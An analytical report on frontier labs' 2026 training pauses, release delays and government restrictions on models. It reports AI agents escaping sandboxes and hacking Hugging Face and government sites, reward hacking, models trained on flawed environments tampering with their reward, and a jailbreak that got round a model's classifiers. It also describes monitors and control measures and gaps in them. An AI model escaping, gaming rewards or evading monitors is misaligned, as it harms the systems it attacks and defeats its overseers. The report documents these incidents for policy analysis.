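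The rules for AI research take effect late. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only safeguard the framework lists for that level is better security. The Critical level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

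Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, whereas OpenAI's is a fivefold speedup. The two companies measure progress differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if OpenAI's progress had sped up only as much as METR found Anthropic's had, OpenAI would probably be well short of the speedup at which it promised to halt.

### What OpenAI did when a model reached the level

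The first test of the promise came in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but the update was still under way when Astra arrived. On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

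OpenAI introduced stricter controls for work on Astra, including isolated test environments and monitoring of every use of the model as an agent, and paused only the work that did not yet meet them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the framework. Read strictly, it required the company to stop all development of Astra until it had a complete Critical standard. Read leniently, it required no halt until OpenAI confirmed the Critical level, and by then OpenAI had specified the controls. The lenient reading seems to fit the text better, but it makes the promise much weaker, because OpenAI could write the standard while continuing some of the work.

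Even so, this is the clearest case in 2026 of a written threshold holding back work on a frontier model. OpenAI tied the August controls to its framework, and a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August. The separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a different model, so it looks more like a judgement made at the time than an application of the framework. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the Astra results as reasons for tightening safeguards. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* also reports that OpenAI presented the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards.

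Some of the rules OpenAI adopted that summer are more specific than the framework. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment test that can block internal use of Astra and similar models. These rules apply directly to research inside the company, whether or not anyone has decided that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement.

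### Google DeepMind's safety-case reviews

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In the September 2025 version, the company committed to reviewing a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a relevant level. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach advanced levels of ability in AI research, which could limit the automation of research even if the company never releases those models. Google's own governance bodies review the safety cases, unlike in the public scheme that Carlsmith proposes. The company aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, but this does not give them the power to stop the company.

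### Who decides and who can check

Anthropic's policy covers internal research mostly through reporting. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the report must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that a new internal model poses significantly greater research or misalignment risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic could therefore use the model to develop its successors for a month or more before outsiders learn of the risks.

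The chief executive has the main say at both companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

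Who was doing this work at OpenAI is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, shortly before the Astra finding. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic promises outsiders more access. The company must get an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at other times. Reviewers see an almost complete report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days. The company must also show the complete report to at least 200 employees. About once a year, it must commission an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. If Anthropic declares that it has met the acceleration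 threshold, the requirement for outside review could soon apply for the first time. But the reviewers can only comment, and Anthropic may act before they finish.

OpenAI promises outside testing of a model only when it decides the deployment warrants it and when such testing is "available and feasible". In August, it said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Neither company promises in its policy to give outsiders the records of computer use that would show whether work had stopped.

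## Training halted or delayed at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Nearly everything outsiders know about the halts of 2026 comes from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. Both companies stopped some training after their models gained unauthorised access to other people's computers. In November Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run, although it says nothing had gone wrong. None of these halts covered all of a company's AI research.

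### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which it does not name. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down. It later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

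OpenAI had already paused internal access to another model, trained for long tasks, after it failed in ways that the usual tests had missed. The company reported the pause in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated the day it discovered the attack.

After the attack, OpenAI first stopped all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI says it restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could resume. In late July it also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold when OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI mentions no pause in pretraining in its account.

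Jobs that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation before they could resume, and riskier jobs needed tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first, so other research waited longer.

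Permanent monitoring may hold back research more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. On a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could therefore do about a sixth less of the monitored work, which over a year is like stopping that work for two months. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI can buy more chips or find monitors that need less computing power, and the amount needed varies a lot between jobs.

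### How much the first pause delayed Astra

OpenAI's separate controls on Astra could also have delayed the model's release. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's hacking abilities.

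OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it disclosed the pause. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a gradual release, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that paying users would get access over the following week.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra would otherwise have come out, but the company discovered the attack 45 days before the release, so the halts that followed delayed it by at most 45 days. The special controls on Astra began on 7 August and can account for at most 27 of those days. The actual delay was probably shorter, since OpenAI may not have been ready to release Astra when it discovered the attack or on 7 August.

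This upper limit applies only to Astra's release date. OpenAI could have kept to its schedule by training the model less and releasing a weaker one. The large RL run was presumably meant to produce a more capable model than OpenAI already had, so if postponing the run delayed progress, the effect would show up in a later model.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 17 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company also said it doubted that the industry had solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

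Three days later, another agent got onto the internet. OpenAI was testing it on an information-search task without internet access, but the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. This was far less serious than the July attack, but it happened 33 days after OpenAI announced its stronger controls, and Kahn concluded that those controls were insufficient.

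OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again, and this time it also stopped using them. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models" would remain stopped until the company had hardened its systems further. Inference means running a trained model. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI later resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal use.

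The second pause therefore restricted the automation of AI research more directly than the first. OpenAI's researchers lost the use of their best models, though Carroll's statement did not cover less capable ones. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much this slowed its research.

OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted 11 days at most. OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

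It is less clear what happened to the large RL run from the summer. Reuters' report on the October announcement covers the training of OpenAI's most advanced models in general and doesn't mention that run. The run may have started on 1 October, started later or been replaced by a different plan.

Outsiders could check only part of this. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Another research firm, Transluce, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, so the incident OpenAI disclosed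 may not have been the only one that weekend. OpenAI had not replied to questions about Transluce's evidence when Kahn's article appeared.

### Anthropic's repairs in the spring

In February, months before any of these attacks, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier version of the model that had not learned these habits, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

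By spring the problem affected more than one model. Companies train models with RL in environments, which each include a practice task, the software it runs in, and a way to score the result. Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

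In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them and its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking or broken tasks, and returned them to use only once they were fixed. Anthropic doesn't say that it stopped training altogether.

Also in April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet certain criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Moving the product engineers would have delayed new features more than research.

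The freeze probably slowed AI progress less than its length suggests. A model learns little of use from a broken task, and a model that can earn rewards by cheating learns to cheat. Fixing the environments would therefore have improved later training as well as safety. Anthropic might have done much of this work even if it cared only about capability.

Still, Anthropic has evidence that these defects are dangerous. It trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic suspects that the repairs may have prevented worse incidents, and that the faults it missed may have contributed to the summer's incidents.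 In some cases, its monitors had flagged a faulty environment but a human reviewer had dismissed the warning.

### Anthropic after its own incidents

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside organisation's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In all these tests the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities.

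Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused RL for several weeks in environments it considered higher-risk. Other RL apparently continued, and the company mentions no pause in pretraining. By 31 August most of the paused RL had resumed, but some environments still needed human review and others needed a better monitor.

Before resuming its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It adapted this monitor for training so that models would have no incentive to learn to evade it. It also asked outside testers to commit to practices such as checking before each test that the sandbox is sealed. Anthropic published the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September, and released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

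Anthropic's public statements lagged behind its actions. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI disclosed its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause. Anthropic's own RL pause was probably under way by then, since it lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of the month. Anyone relying on Anthropic's statements that day would have concluded that only OpenAI had stopped any training.

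### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic could extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay did not apply to the rest of Anthropic's research and development.

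Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would halve its lead, but only if the company's other work stopped too. This is why Lifland expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only days.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. This measure bears most directly on the automation of AI research, but it also has the least public detail. CyberScoop, which quotes the passage, does not name the model or report how long the delay lasted or which uses were still allowed.

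Anthropic also announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models and a trial of a 14-day waiting period at the same time. The pretraining delay applies to a model that does not exist yet. It is a separate decision from the delay in releasing Anthropic's latest model, although CyberScoop reported the two as the same.

The staff moves may outlast all of these delays. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that in recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work, with no date for their return. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Unlike the product engineers in April, these people had been working on the models themselves. RogerDearnaley, commenting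 on StanislavKrym's post, treats the moves as a sign that Anthropic was doing more than delaying one run. But outsiders don't know how many people stayed behind, so they can't tell how much the moves reduced capability research.

RogerDearnaley also suggests two reasons Anthropic might have felt able to wait. Chinese developers were falling behind because US companies had made it harder for them to train on US models' output, and OpenAI had already lost about as much time as Anthropic would by waiting. The second reason holds only if one counts OpenAI's wait for its large RL run, since its two training pauses add up to about three and a half weeks at most. If this explanation is right, Anthropic might not have delayed pretraining over the same shortfall had a rival been close behind.

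Anthropic also had reasons to look careful. It had gone public on 19 November, the day more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after its announcement. Investors may have been reacting to other news, such as rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Even so, the rise weakens the argument that Anthropic must have been sincere because the announcement was bad for business. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it is forced to act in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

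### The employees' letter

In late July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter warns that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control AI systems. It argues that society may need the option to slow development, but that competition discourages each company and country from doing so alone.

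The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both of their companies endorsed the letter within hours, according to Nolan. The letter did not ask any company to stop work. Another signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

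Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in this objection and in the charges of virtue signalling and naivety about China. The later pauses partly support the critics, because they show that a company can stop some of its own training at short notice. But the pauses were short and partial, so they don't show that a company would stop for long while its rivals continued, which was the signatories' concern.

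Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. OpenAI took its first measures immediately after it discovered the attack, so the letter is unlikely to have caused those. Anthropic also attributed its RL pause to the incidents. The letter may have made both companies more willing to publicise what they had done. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a possible success for the letter, but wanted the next pause to come before a loss of control. Anthropic's pretraining delay in November is closer to what he wanted than any of the summer's pauses.

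Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses as a first step. But he told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

Events in the rest of the autumn supported what Adler had said. OpenAI had another escape less than three weeks after he spoke, despite its new controls. In every case the company itself chose what to stop, set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. An ad hoc pause can be the right response to an emergency, but rivals can't plan around one, and nobody can predict whether the next shortfall will lead to a halt.

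### Other developers

There is no public record of a comparable halt at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. On 2 September, Nolan described Anthropic as only the second of the leading companies to reveal one. On 1 December, Gangwar (2026) was still asking in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would slow down.

CyberScoop reports that models from Google and Meta, among others, also escaped their internal test environments over the summer. In August, Axios wrote that every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents. So the lack of known halts at other companies can't be because only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models misbehaved.

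The other companies may have kept training, or they may have paused without announcing it. Anthropic seems to have first described its February rollback six months later and its April freeze more than four months later. OpenAI took three weeks to disclose that its training had resumed. Google DeepMind's internal safety-case reviews could also hold back a model without outsiders hearing of it. If the other companies did keep training, the halts slowed the field as a whole less than they slowed OpenAI and Anthropic.

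### What the companies' own reports can show

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | When the company described it | Outside evidence of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to RL environments in production | About a month | 31 August | None known |
| OpenAI, July | RL on models meant for release | Two weeks | 18 August | Attack on Hugging Face; review by Redwood Research |
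| OpenAI, August | Largest planned RL run; many Astra jobs | No end date known for the large run | 7 and 18 August | None known when work stopped |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments; some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments | 31 August | UK AI Security Institute's report |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days at most | 25 September; restart on 23 October | Possible related incident reported by Transluce |
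| Anthropic, date unknown | Full internal deployment of one model | Unknown | 30 November | None known |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | 30 November | No incident, according to Amodei |

The evidence is strongest for the pauses that followed incidents. People outside the companies knew about some of the attacks, so there is little doubt the shortfalls were real. The companies also interrupted work already under way, which is good evidence that it would otherwise have continued. The pretraining delay is harder to assess because the work had not begun, and outsiders have only Amodei's word for the original start date.

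Some of what the companies report about themselves is more believable because it is embarrassing. Anthropic had little to gain by admitting that it had accidentally trained on its models' reasoning, or OpenAI by admitting a second escape so soon after announcing new controls. Their claims about how much they gave up for safety deserve less trust, because each company benefits from appearing to have made a sacrifice. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Amodei of a very substantial delay, but neither company has published the original schedules or records of computer use that would let others work out how much was lost.

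METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with what the company calls "employee-like access", according to CyberScoop. They might be able to check when Anthropic planned to start pretraining and what its computers did in the meantime, and to publish what they find if Anthropic allows it.

For now, the companies' reports are good evidence that safety shortfalls interrupted frontier training in 2026, usually for weeks and never across a whole company. They don't show that the interruptions delayed any level of AI capability. Astra's release was probably delayed by somewhat less than the 45-day maximum, and the model with the longest announced delay hasn't started training.

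## Models withheld from the public or released to a few

Outsiders can check a delayed release more easily than a halted training run, because everyone can see when a model goes on sale. They usually can't see what the company does with the model before then. Developers have held back finished models for days to months, and the US government did the same in June 2026.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it released a small version first, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes the delay to general caution, since OpenAI didn't know what the model could do. He thinks the concern was reasonable even though GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

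The nine-month delay gave OpenAI and its partners time to study how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two recent computer science graduates had already published their own replica of the full model in August.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023 after about six months of safety work. The delay produced a better-behaved model, which on OpenAI's own tests was 82% less likely than the previous model to answer requests for forbidden content. But some people were already using an early version during the delay, because Microsoft had put it into its Bing search engine five weeks before the release. That version sometimes insulted or threatened users.

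### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on abilities and risks, gives the model's hacking skills as the main reason. The model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Mowshowitz thought selling it to anyone with a credit card would have caused chaos.

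Anthropic instead offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities by the time of the announcement. The company later extended access to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

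Anthropic notes in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale. The company used its own judgement at the time, as it did for its training halts later in the year.

### One model, two products

The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to all customers and Claude Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from believing that no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version.

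Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier blocks a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards so that defenders can use its hacking skills.

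Anthropic closed the gap in two ways, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore fixed part of the shortfall and made up for the rest by giving some customers a worse product. Because developers can block more requests in this way, misuse limits deployment less than it first appears, as long as the classifiers work and customers put up with the refusals.

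The main benefit of the wait was a head start for people defending computer systems. Its length depends on when attackers could get similar abilities elsewhere. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while writing about a third as much text. Sol went on general sale on 9 July, 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's restraint seems to have given defenders about three months before a rival was selling a comparable model. Sol had safeguards of its own, so attackers did not get all of its abilities that day.

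### The pause on general release

By November, Anthropic's safeguards had fallen behind again. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches, which Amodei did not name. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

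CyberScoop seems to have confused the release pause with Anthropic's separate delay in pretraining when it reported that the pause would last six weeks and could be extended in January. In the passage above, Amodei ties the release pause only to better classifiers. If the pause began after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it had lasted at most three weeks when he announced it. The April decision covered one model, but this pause covers every new frontier model. It could therefore last much longer than nine weeks if each new model needs better classifiers than the last. This is fairly strong evidence that a safety shortfall can limit deployment, since Anthropic was giving up sales of models it would otherwise have launched. But as with the training halts, Anthropic judges its own progress, and outsiders don't know the original release dates.

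### Publicity and computing power

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Any company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell faces the same suspicion. With Mythos Preview, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could check the danger, because they are partners in Project Glasswing and can test whether a reported software flaw exists. This shows that the model's abilities were real, which critics could reasonably doubt in GPT-2's case. It reveals little about Anthropic's motives, because a real danger can also bring good publicity.

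Some people also suspect that a company without enough chips to serve a large model will restrict access and present this as caution. Anthropic did ration Fable 5. Most subscribers could use it at no extra cost only until 22 June. After that, they were to pay with credits until the company could include it in subscriptions again. When the model returned in July after the government's intervention, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, and then had to pay with credits.

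A shortage of chips does not fully explain the decision, however, because a company can reduce demand by raising the price. Mythos Preview cost Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and $125 per million tokens of output. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for Sol. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to the public at the Glasswing price or a higher one and kept demand within its capacity. A shortage also would not explain why Anthropic limited its partners to cybersecurity work. It may have reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by withholding the model, since the company could not have served every customer anyway.

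Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Testing this would require the company's sales forecasts and its plans for computing power, which it hasn't published.

### The government's order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which required agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press'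 *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

Before the framework existed, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released the models. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

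Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, explains the probable legal basis in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. US export regulations cover technology as well as goods, and they treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible but was less sure that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

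The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the shortfall was. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could produce a working cyber weapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

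Anthropic says that the jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the company tested less capable models, many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If these tests are right, attackers could already get the same help without the jailbreak.

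The government still had a reasonable argument. Anthropic had justified selling the model by citing the strength of its safeguards, and someone had got past them within days. Officials could not immediately know whether the same method would unlock something worse. But according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". The safety concern was probably real, but it doesn't seem enough to explain such a drastic response.

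Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. The company says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, about 100 according to *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access*, a post on LessWrong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days off the market.

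The dispute also showed that there is no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. Such a scale might have shortened or prevented the withdrawal if the government had accepted the company's tests.

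### GPT-5.6 and the licensing question

On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners and said the government had asked for the limit. According to the law firm Steptoe, about 20 organisations approved by the White House got access, and there was no way to apply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. The public got the models 13 days later, on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

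OpenAI gave its own safety reason for a phased release. It had judged that Sol was below its Critical level for hacking, but it warned that tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It also planned to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards blocked too much legitimate work. Still, OpenAI had decided that the models were safe enough, and Altman's comment suggests that it would have launched them without the preview if the government had not asked for one.

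OpenAI objected to this kind of access process becoming the long-term default. Adam Conner goes further in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. He argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos, and that the executive branch may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. He wants Congress to define that power and let courts review its use.

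The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, and the executive order disclaims licensing, so "licensing system" describes the practical effect better than the law. The secrecy affects safety as well as fairness, because a developer that doesn't know the standard can't design its safeguards to meet it. The length of a delay may then depend more on the developer's relations with officials than on how safe its model is.

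### Misuse or misalignment

Nearly all of these cases concern misuse:

| Model | Who held it back | Main stated concern | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Fake news, spam and abuse | Almost nine months for the full model |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Harmful and false answers | About six months |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Hacking | Nine weeks until Fable 5; never generally released itself |
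| Fable 5 | US government | A jailbreak that helped with hacking | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Hacking, under the June order | 13 days |
| New Anthropic models | Anthropic | Weak misuse classifiers | Until the classifiers improve; reported by CyberScoop as six weeks, with a possible extension |

GPT-4 is a partial exception, because OpenAI also worked to make it more truthful and better at staying within the limits the company had set. The controls OpenAI placed on Astra in August fit the main pattern, since they also concerned hacking.

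Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview for both misuse and misalignment, which allows a direct comparison. Before giving an early version to staff for widespread use, the company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, the first time it had done so, to get some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. Concern about misalignment therefore delayed internal use by a day, while concern about misuse delayed general release by nine weeks.

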